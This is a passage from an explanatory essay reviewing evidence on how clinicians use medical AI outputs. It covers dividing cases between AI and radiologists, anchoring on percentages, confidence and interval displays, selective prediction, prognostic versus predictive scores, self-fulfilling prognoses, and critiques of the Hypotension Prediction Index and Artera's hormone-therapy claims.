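If clinicians often combine AI's opinion with their own badly, one remedy is to make clinicians and AI responsible for different parts of the work. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this for radiologists, calling it "role separation". Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. In his talk, Rajpurkar suggested letting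 AI read the cases where its confidence is high and showing its opinion to clinicians only when the clinicians are unsure.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays. The AI is confident about 600 of them and gets 99% of those right. It gets 75% of the other 400 right. A radiologist gets 92% right on those 600 and 85% right on the other 400.

| Who reads the X-rays | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI reads all of them | 894 |
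| Radiologist reads all of them | 892 |
| AI reads the 600, radiologist reads the 400 | 934 |

Dividing the reading between the AI and the radiologist works better than either does alone, and nobody has to weigh one opinion against another. It also cuts the radiologist's reading by more than half.

There is little direct evidence for the proposal. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts. MASAI is a partial precedent, because the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one always did.

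Letting AI handle cases alone would also be standalone use, which the labels of adjunctive tools rule out. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar said that independent bodies might have to certify such systems. He also said that AI cannot yet handle routine work as broadly as a senior trainee.

Others want to improve the partnership instead. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. It cites an experiment in which skilled clinicians gave up correct judgements when the AI's answer differed from theirs. This is odd evidence for teamwork, since clinicians can defer to a wrong answer only if they see it. The results of Everett and colleagues support teamwork better, because they show that a carefully designed exchange can bring doctors close to the model's level of performance.

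The more serious problem with role separation is that it relies on the AI correctly identifying the cases it can handle. If the hospital in the example bought a new scanner and the AI's accuracy on its 600 "confident" X-rays fell from 99% to 90%, the divided system would get 880 right, fewer than the radiologist alone. When the British researchers connected Google's mammography software to 12 working screening sites, they found that the data had shifted enough that the software's threshold needed resetting. A hospital that divides its cases would have to keep sending some of the AI's share to radiologists as a check, or it might not notice such a shift for years.

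## Why does a single number persuade, and does showing it differently help?

Dividing the cases would spare clinicians from weighing an AI's percentage, but most who use AI still have to weigh one. An oncologist may have several pages of notes on a patient's lymph nodes, other illnesses and wishes, and a single figure from the AI, such as a 34% risk of recurrence. The figure might influence her more than its accuracy warrants because people's estimates stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. It might also seem certain because it is precise, be easier to use than the notes, or make her decision look impartial. Researchers have tested anchoring with medical AI, but the evidence for the other explanations comes mainly from hotel bookings, guessing games and history.

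### Anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

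An AI's percentage does have something to do with the question, so a doctor who moves towards it may be reasoning well. Researchers measure how far she moves with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it fully. The lung specialist in the earlier example put a man's risk of cancer at 10% before a tool gave him 40%. Because she had already taken his smoking into account, the right answer was 18%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.27. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, but general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk gave it about 0.54. At that weight, the specialist would reach 26% and order a biopsy, even though the right answer is below her 20% threshold. But if all the tool's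 evidence were new to her, the right weight would be 1, and 0.54 would be too low.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. The influence was stronger under time pressure and weaker among more experienced experts. The paper calls this anchoring, but experts who sensibly averaged two useful estimates would produce the same pattern. Time pressure could strengthen the effect because a hurried expert has less reason to trust her own estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, although more than half of the changes that moved an estimate across the 25% threshold were wrong.

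A better test gives everyone the same AI output and varies only when they see it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, did this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. An AI gave each finding a confidence from 0 to 100%, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could change them after seeing it.

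When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who had seen the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered before seeing them. Both groups had the same information by the end, so this looks like anchoring, although a gap of that size between such small groups could be chance. The gap was 11 percentage points for findings that did not need urgent care and 2 points for those that did. The radiologists may have examined the images more carefully themselves when the animal's life could depend on the answer.

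### Precision, ease and authority

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments by Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014) on how people interpret precise numbers. Participants judged supposed geography experts to be more confident when their answers had more digits. In a price-guessing game, players preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 over those who gave round ones like $60.

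This is a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who says $63 probably has a reason for not saying $60. But software can display 23.7% as easily as 24%, whatever the quality of the data behind it. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues rebuilt 10,000 times gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%, so a decimal place would have added no useful information.

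Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe their earlier work, in which a number's precision stopped influencing people who had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. If doctors respond to software in the same way, those who know that a tool is poorly calibrated at their hospital would probably pay less attention to its decimals. This is a guess, because these experiments on precision did not involve doctors using AI.

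People also give numbers more weight than words or pictures when they compare options. In *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, and the other half saw the reverse. Of those who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers.

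Chang and colleagues found this pattern in 20 experiments on choices such as hiring, promotion and charitable giving. They attribute it partly to the fact that subtracting one number from another is easier than saying how much better "good" is than "fair". The effect was weaker when the numbers were hard to process and stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers. People did not seem to infer that an attribute mattered more because it was given as a number. In a related experiment on restaurants, they were about equally likely to call cost the more important attribute whether or not it appeared as a number.

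Chicago Booth gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer, whose life expectancy is easier to quantify than her quality of life. The oncologist with the 34% faces a similar imbalance if her notes describe the side effects of treatment only as "troublesome". When Chang and colleagues presented both sides of a promotion decision in the same format, either as numbers or as words, the distortion disappeared. A hospital could try showing the rates of serious side effects next to the AI's risk estimate. That might help, but the experiments did not test doctors using AI tools, and some things that matter to patients can't be expressed as rates.

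In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often turn to calculation because outsiders distrust their personal judgement, and a decision that follows a number looks impartial. His examples include the US Army engineers who used cost-benefit analysis to defend their choice of public works. This historical evidence doesn't measure how clinicians respond to AI, but his argument fits the mock lawsuits in which jurors were harder on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI result. A hospital would add to this pressure if it asked doctors to explain every departure from a score but never asked why they had followed one.

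### Seven probabilities, one probability or similar pictures

If the form of a number affects how much it persuades, a different form might lead to better decisions. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. Their 302 readers came from 41 countries, and 56% were board-certified dermatologists. Each reader diagnosed batches of 28 images of pigmented skin lesions, four for each of seven diagnoses. They answered without help and then again with one of four kinds of support.

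| Support | Effect on correct diagnoses | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (starting point) | 5.6 seconds |
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human readers who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

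The seven probabilities helped much more than the single one when readers had to name one of seven diagnoses. A malignancy probability of 84% makes a harmless mole unlikely, but it doesn't help a reader choose between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. If the question had been whether to take a biopsy, the single figure might have been more useful, as Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge.

The similar images failed for a different reason. Readers had to compare the lesion with dozens of small pictures and work out the diagnosis themselves, and they opened fewer pictures as the test went on. This fits the idea that people use whatever is easiest, although a better design for the pictures might have helped more.

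Tschandl and colleagues conclude that good AI support made doctors more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. The evidence is weaker for individual readers, who averaged 77.0% when shown the AI's seven probabilities, while the AI averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. The clearest gain over the AI came from combining its probabilities with the pooled answers of many readers. This combination was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the AI on the same images, but few patients have access to many dermatologists.

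Experts benefited by about 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but not when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. The least experienced readers could not use that rule safely, because they tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they had felt sure of it.

In a further test with 155 readers, the researchers made some of the output misleading. Where the AI had ranked the correct diagnosis first, they swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. Compared with their unaided answers, the median reader gained 9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities and lost 6.3 points with the misleading ones. Readers at every level of experience could be misled.

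Seeing a list of seven probabilities instead of a single verdict did not protect these readers from the AI's errors. They were more likely to abandon their own diagnosis when the AI gave another a much higher probability, and mostly kept it only if the AI ranked it second or third. This habit works well unless the AI gives the wrong disease the highest probability.

The same paper includes a small test closer to clinical practice. Eleven doctors reconsidered suspicious lesions from patients they had treated months earlier, without knowing the patients had been theirs. After seeing the AI's probabilities, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. The researchers report no matching increase in wrong switches for malignant lesions.

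### Percentages, categories and flags

The veterinary experiment shows how strongly a flag can influence people who can also see the percentage. Among radiologists who had the AI's output from the start, 20% reported a finding when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% did so when it was between 60% and 65%. The two ranges differ little in confidence, but the red triangle appeared only in the higher one. For radiologists who had answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%.

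This matters because a score near a cut-off may fall on either side of it by chance, as one tissue sample's did in the tests of ArteraAI Breast. Showing the doctor the score alongside the flag should help her recognise such a case, but the veterinary results suggest she may respond to the flag anyway. A designer who wants her to weigh the percentage may have to leave the flag out.

Most recent studies can't show which format is best, because they compare one format with no AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), 13 clinicians saw categories without probabilities. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (2026), readers saw a two-way classification with a heatmap. The four radiologists in *Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound* (2026) saw a percentage, a four-level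 category and a low/high label together, so the study can't show which of them had an effect. The skin-cancer studies tabulated in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) also used different formats, such as a list of the top three diagnoses in one and a probability from 0 to 100% in another.

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), radiologists read 258 cases alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI that drew a box around the lesion and gave a likelihood of malignancy. They rated each lesion on a scale from −100 to +100 and decided whether to recall the patient. The AI slightly improved how well their ratings separated cancers from benign lesions, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of their decisions. A percentage can shift a doctor's opinion without changing what happens to many patients. The radiologists also read faster with the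 AI, though some of that may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares formats directly. It tested 300 novices who were learning to recognise blasts, a kind of cancerous white blood cell. They judged 100 cells with the correct answers provided, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then judged new cells without it. During practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were often too cautious. Others saw recalibrated probabilities, which were accurate and often close to certain, and others saw only the category.

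In this study, the poorly calibrated AI made people's own probabilities better calibrated, perhaps because its caution discouraged the novices from claiming to be certain. But they took the final test without the AI, so it measured what they had learned. A doctor using the AI's percentage for a patient still needs it to be accurate, because Bayes' rule gives the wrong answer if she enters 70% when the true figure is 90%.

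### Why less reliance isn't enough

Many proposed remedies aim to make clinicians rely less on AI, which can backfire when the tool is usually right in the cases where they disagree. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a tool about 260 of 1,000 patients, and the tool is right about 180 of them and wrong about 80. She has been following it every time, and her hospital redesigns the screen to make her more sceptical.

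| Her response to the new screen | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| She still follows all the advice | 0 of 80 | 0 of 180 | 900 |
| She rejects half of it at random | 40 of 80 | 90 of 180 | 850 |
| She rejects half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice | 40 of 80 | 18 of 180 | 922 |

A study that counted only rejected errors would rate random scepticism as highly as good judgement, even though random scepticism leaves 72 more patients with a wrong answer. To rely on the tool appropriately, she must reject wrong advice more often than right advice, and much more often if the tool is usually right, so a useful remedy must help her tell the two apart.

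### Showing the model's confidence

A confidence figure seems well suited to this because it marks the predictions most likely to be wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers gave an answer, then chose between their own and the AI's. Some also saw accurate figures for how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

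Workers who did not see the model's confidence chose its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Workers who saw the confidence chose the model's answer more often when it was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing how often the workers and the AI were right. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate even on the cases where it was unsure, so workers gained nothing by replacing its doubtful predictions with their own. When the AI was confident, workers seldom disagreed with it anyway. Some workers also knew the person's marital status, an important fact that the AI lacked, but this made no significant difference. A doctor who has examined the patient may have more information of their own, so confidence figures could work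 better in a clinic than they did in this study.

Instead of a confidence figure, another nine workers saw how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. This improved neither their trust nor their accuracy, but the group was very small. Heatmaps also did little to help the hospital clinicians who saw biased predictions.

The skin-cancer readers show that doctors respond to the size of a probability, and that this can harm their diagnoses when the probability is wrong. Confidence figures help only if the model is less confident when it makes mistakes. The breast-tissue test of language models described earlier found no such pattern, so a doctor who trusted those figures would have gained nothing from them.

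### Showing an interval

An interval should counter the false impression of precision, since a doctor who sees "8% to 58%" can hardly treat the patient's risk as a settled 24%. But these experiments did not test whether intervals help clinicians make better decisions, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In surveys of the public by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), people told in words that a figure was uncertain noticed the uncertainty more than people who saw a range.

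A doctor could also take a narrow interval to mean that the outcome is certain. Intervals tend to be wider for groups with few patients in the training data, so if doctors ignored the tool whenever the interval was wide, those groups would lose whatever benefit its correct predictions offered.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

An oncologist who writes down her own estimate before seeing the AI's can't anchor on the AI's estimate, but she may anchor on her own. The eight veterinary radiologists who answered first assessed 10,560 findings and changed only 70 answers after seeing the AI's. They revised about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were.

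Fogliato and colleagues examined the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most reliable. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who had answered before seeing its output were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had seen it from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%, respectively.

If those differences are real, answering first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right. It helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. Overall accuracy was 90% for radiologists who answered first and 91% for the others, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference is real. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before they saw GPT-4's analysis also scored slightly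 lower than those who saw it first.

The feared slowdown did not appear. Radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Those who had answered first found the AI less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, which is worrying because disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

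Recording an answer first also gives a hospital a record of what its doctors thought without the AI, a benefit these accuracy figures don't measure. The hospital needs that record to know whether the tool is helping or misleading its doctors.

### Forcing a pause

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. People had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. None required a written justification. The 199 participants, who were online workers and not clinicians, looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. The simulated AI was correct for 75% of the meals.

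When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation followed it 64% of the time. With a forced pause, this fell to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient despite the AI's error rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% for people who had no AI.

Across all the meals, however, the pause made no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, rejecting some good suggestions along with the bad ones. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

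People also rated the system as more complex when it made them pause, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Those who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences might pick a version that makes them less careful. In a clinic, a 30-second wait for each of 40 patients would take 20 minutes a day, and a doctor who spent the wait answering messages would gain nothing from it.

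*To Trust or to Think* also tested a milder alternative that showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. This did not work significantly better than the explanation alone.

A pause might be worthwhile if the software imposed it only where a mistake would be serious or the AI was likely to be wrong. Doctors would then accept most correct suggestions without delay. This is difficult because, as with dividing the cases, the software has to identify which of its predictions are doubtful.

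### Withholding doubtful output

Software that can detect a doubtful prediction could hide it. Developers usually assume that a clinician will then decide as she would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were likely to mislead them.

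Without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the conditions the AI tended to get wrong. When they saw its wrong scores, that rate fell to 50%. Hiding the scores recovered part of the loss, but the clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. The increase in untreated conditions was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

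Some of them may have taken a hidden score to mean that nothing was wrong. They had all ticked a box beforehand confirming that a hidden score might or might not indicate the condition, so a clear instruction did not prevent the problem. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, in this illness, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one. A hospital that hid doubtful scores to reduce automation bias could therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still harm more patients.

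The experiment also tested the method under easier conditions than real use. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so they hid every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. Real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will fail to hide some confident errors and will hide more correct predictions that clinicians could have used.

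### Training

General warnings about AI seem to offer limited protection, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested. Feedback on real cases may work better because it shows a doctor where a particular tool goes wrong. The analysis by Berger and colleagues gives some support for this, though the evidence is uncertain.

Training can also improve clinicians' own ability to diagnose. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their AI gave unusual weight to the skin around a lesion when it predicted actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. They taught 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin, and the students' rate of correct diagnoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% for actinic keratosis and from 55.2% to 59.1% across all seven diagnoses. The same students took the test before and after the lesson, so practice may account for some of the gain.

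The lesson taught the students a fact they could check for themselves, not whether to trust the AI more or less. A doctor who has learned to look at the surrounding skin can still do so when the software misdiagnoses her patient.

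## What happens when a predicted risk guides treatment?

Even when a doctor gives an AI's percentage the right weight, it may not help her choose a treatment. A prognostic result estimates what is likely to happen to a patient, while a predictive result, in the sense oncologists use, estimates how much a particular treatment would change that. TumorSight Risk, for example, is only prognostic, so its score doesn't show how much chemotherapy would lower a woman's risk of recurrence.

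### Why the patient at highest risk may not gain most

The benefit of a treatment is the difference between two risks:

benefit = risk without the treatment − risk with the treatment

Suppose two men have cancer. One has a 40% risk of metastasis without a certain drug and a 38% risk with it. The other has a 15% risk without it and a 5% risk with it. The first man is at much higher risk, but the drug would prevent metastasis in only 2 in 100 men like him, compared with 10 in 100 men like the second. If a hospital had enough of the drug for only one of them and chose by risk, it would treat the man less likely to benefit.

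Choosing whom to treat by their risk works well if a treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevented a quarter of heart attacks would lower a 40% risk to 30% and an 8% risk to 6%, so the high-risk patient would gain five times as much. Doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs for roughly this reason. But a prognostic score can't show whether a given treatment works this way, because its developers trained it on what happened to patients under the care those patients received.

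### Hormone therapy for prostate cancer

To find out who benefits from a treatment, researchers need to compare similar patients who did and did not receive it, ideally in a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used data from a trial that had randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy, which can cause hot flushes, loss of muscle and sexual problems. The researchers trained an AI model on biopsy images and clinical data from other trials. Without changing it further, they then used it to sort the men in this trial into those likely to benefit from hormone therapy ("positive") and the rest ("negative").

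| Model's result | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| All men | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% |

Hormone therapy prevented metastasis in about 10 of every 100 men with a positive result, but in only about 1 of every 200 men with a negative result. The difference between the two groups in the treatment's relative effect was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

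The table also shows why "high risk" can be an incomplete description: which group is at higher risk depends on the treatment. Men who tested positive had about twice the metastasis rate of men who tested negative when both received radiotherapy alone, but their rate was, if anything, lower than that of negative men when hormone therapy was added.

A man with a negative result may still benefit from hormone therapy. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit among men with negative results ran from 2.8 percentage points of harm to 3.7 points of benefit, and some men would accept four months of side effects for a gain of 3 points. The researchers also did not find that the model identified men who would live longer overall with hormone therapy, perhaps because 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer.

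The model's maker, Artera, helped fund the study. The preprint describes the two statisticians who ran the validation as independent but lists both as Artera staff, so they were presumably independent only of the people who built the model.

On its product page, Artera claims that only about a third of men benefit from adding hormone therapy. This is misleading, because the researchers chose a cut-off that classed about a third of the men in the development data as positive. Even among positive men in the trial, about 86 in 100 would have had no metastasis within 15 years without hormone therapy. The page also gives different patient numbers from the published study (for instance, 673 positive men instead of 543) but the same hazard ratios.

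The FDA's 2025 authorisation covers only the ten-year risk estimates. Artera sells the hormone-therapy prediction as part of a laboratory test, which its product page says the FDA has neither cleared nor approved. That test combines images with clinical data, while the authorised software, according to the FDA's summary, analyses only the images and prints any clinical data on the report.

In the FDA's validation data, 28.1% of men in the authorised software's high-risk category had a metastasis within ten years, compared with 3.3% in the low-risk category. An oncologist who sees "high risk" on the report has good reason to worry about her patient, but she doesn't yet know whether hormone therapy would help him more than it would help a man at lower risk.

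### When a prediction makes itself come true

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to act in a way that causes the predicted outcome. Suppose a model marks 100 patients in intensive care as certain to die, although 20 of them would survive with full treatment. Their doctors believe the model and withdraw treatment from all 100, who then die. Anyone who checks the records will conclude that the model was perfect, because nothing in them distinguishes the 20 patients who could have lived from the 80 who could not. A new model trained on those records will learn to make the same mistake.

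Doctors' own forecasts carried this danger long before AI. After a cardiac arrest, a doctor may withdraw life support because she expects severe brain damage. Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied 4,265 patients taken to hospital after an arrest. Among those who died there, about a third died after doctors withdrew treatment for this reason within 72 hours, which is often too early for a reliable forecast. The researchers used the outcomes of similar patients whose treatment continued to estimate that 26% of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn early might have survived, and 16% might have recovered well enough to function independently. The doctors may have noticed bad signs that the records didn't capture, in which case these estimates are too high.

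Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) followed 109 patients with a severe brain haemorrhage whose families and doctors had agreed not to limit resuscitation for the first five days. A standard prognostic score predicted that half would die within 30 days, but only about 20% did. The gap is large, though families who agreed not to limit resuscitation may have differed from those who didn't, and many of the survivors were severely disabled. The score was based on earlier patients, some of whose doctors had limited their care, so its predictions may partly have reflected those decisions.

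### How a model can stay accurate and do harm

The model in the intensive care example was wrong from the start. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that even a model that is accurate before doctors use it can harm patients, while appearing just as good or better afterwards.

They give the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

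| | Alive at six months when everyone had radiotherapy | Alive at six months when only slow-growing tumours did |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's AUC goes up because the new policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

The proof covers a deliberately simple case, with one yes/no feature, one treatment, and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups, reserving it for patients with a good outlook can raise the AUC but never lower it, whatever the hospital did before. The change harms the patients who lose the treatment if the hospital had treated everyone, and benefits those who gain it if the hospital had treated no one.

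When doctors use a model to decide which patients to treat, its AUC can make it look less useful than it is. If the model correctly identifies patients who are likely to have a heart attack and their doctors prevent most of the attacks, those patients will have heart attacks at a rate much closer to everyone else's. The AUC falls because the model has helped, and a hospital that judged it by AUC alone might stop using it.

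In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with rising AUCs even when the treatment effects were of ordinary size and similar in both groups. They also point to a real prognostic score for small-cell lung cancer, intended to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. This doesn't show that the score has harmed anyone, but harm from this kind of use could go unnoticed.

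Checking calibration is more informative. In the example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 30% now survive, so an audit would detect the change. The researchers proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is useless for treatment decisions.

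A model may be worse than useless if it was trained on the results of bad decisions. If the intensive care model had been trained at a hospital that already withdrew care from all such patients, it would be perfectly calibrated before and after it was introduced, and 20 in every 100 of these patients would still die unnecessarily.

This is a problem for regulators, because the FDA's and the European Medicines Agency's guidance on monitoring AI centres on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier, but other changes at the hospital could explain any difference.

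### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Randomised trials have tested the Hypotension Prediction Index, a widely studied tool made by Edwards Lifesciences, in the operating theatre. Anaesthetists monitor a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, because patients whose pressure falls below 65 mmHg have more kidney and heart damage after surgery. The index analyses the pressure wave and displays a number from 0 to 100. Higher numbers mean that a fall below 65 mmHg is more likely in the next few minutes. The FDA classes the index as an adjunctive indicator.

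Early trials had conflicting results. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, anaesthetists in one group had to start treatment when the index reached 85. Hypotension was measured by combining how far and for how long blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. Among the 99 patients analysed, the typical amount was 0.16 mmHg in the index group and 0.50 mmHg in the other. The index group also had more episodes of high blood pressure and received more of a drug that raises blood pressure. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a trial of 214 patients by Maheshwari and colleagues in which the index did not reduce hypotension. The anaesthetists may not have followed its alerts, some of which left little time to act.

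In the study that introduced the index, its AUC was 0.95 five minutes before an episode of hypotension, and at one cut-off it appeared to catch more than 60% of episodes with no false predictions. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) thought this implausibly good and, in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced it to how the developers had chosen their data.

For patients who became hypotensive, the developers used readings from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. For comparison, they used readings from the midpoint of 30-minute periods in which pressure stayed above 75, so every reading below 75 in the data came from a patient who was about to become hypotensive. On this data, an algorithm could predict hypotension whenever the current pressure was below 75 and never be wrong, but in a real operation, pressure often dips to 72 and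 recovers. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the healthy group and then "predicting" disease in everyone under 60.

Because the developers also trained the index on data selected this way, it may do little more than track the current pressure. Only one earlier validation study had compared the two. The index did better, with an AUC of 0.926 against 0.807 for the current pressure, but Enevoldsen and Vistisen saw signs of the same selection problem in the index's results. Later evidence supports their concern. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the current pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99, close to a perfect match. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective* also found that the index predicted hypotension no better than a simple pressure threshold.

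*Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024) answers part of the criticism. Four of its ten authors worked for Edwards, the index's maker. The paper acknowledges that the original validation compared selected cases and left out a "grey zone" of pressures, and it re-analyses nine earlier studies with a method meant to reflect real use. Better testing can correct an inflated accuracy figure, but it doesn't change what the algorithm learned from the original data.

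An index that mostly tracks blood pressure could still have reduced hypotension in the 99-patient trial. The rule to act when the index reached 85 probably led anaesthetists to treat patients while their pressure was in the low 70s, earlier than they otherwise would have. An ordinary alarm set at that pressure might have worked as well at no extra cost, and a comparison with usual care can't rule this out.

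The alarms are also hard to judge once anaesthetists act on them. According to *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, Rellum and colleagues found that hypotension followed 55.6% of alarms in surgery, typically only 2.6 minutes later. When blood pressure stays normal after an alarm, either the alarm was false or the anaesthetist prevented hypotension, and the recording alone may not show which.

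Patients care most about having fewer complications. In a 2025 trial of 917 patients having abdominal surgery, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues found moderate or severe kidney injury in 6.1% of those whose anaesthetists used the index and 7.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The index may reduce the time patients spend with low blood pressure, but there is no good evidence yet that it prevents the organ damage that low blood pressure is thought to cause.

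### Telling oncologists who may die soon

A prediction of death can lead to a conversation about what the patient wants, and need not lead to less treatment. At the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used a model's estimates of six-month mortality to prompt "serious illness conversations", in which clinicians ask patients what they understand about their illness and what matters most to them. Clinicians received a weekly email that listed their high-risk patients and showed how many of these conversations they had held compared with their colleagues. They then received text reminders on the day of an appointment. Groups of clinicians started at different, randomly assigned times, so the researchers could compare those who had started with those still waiting.

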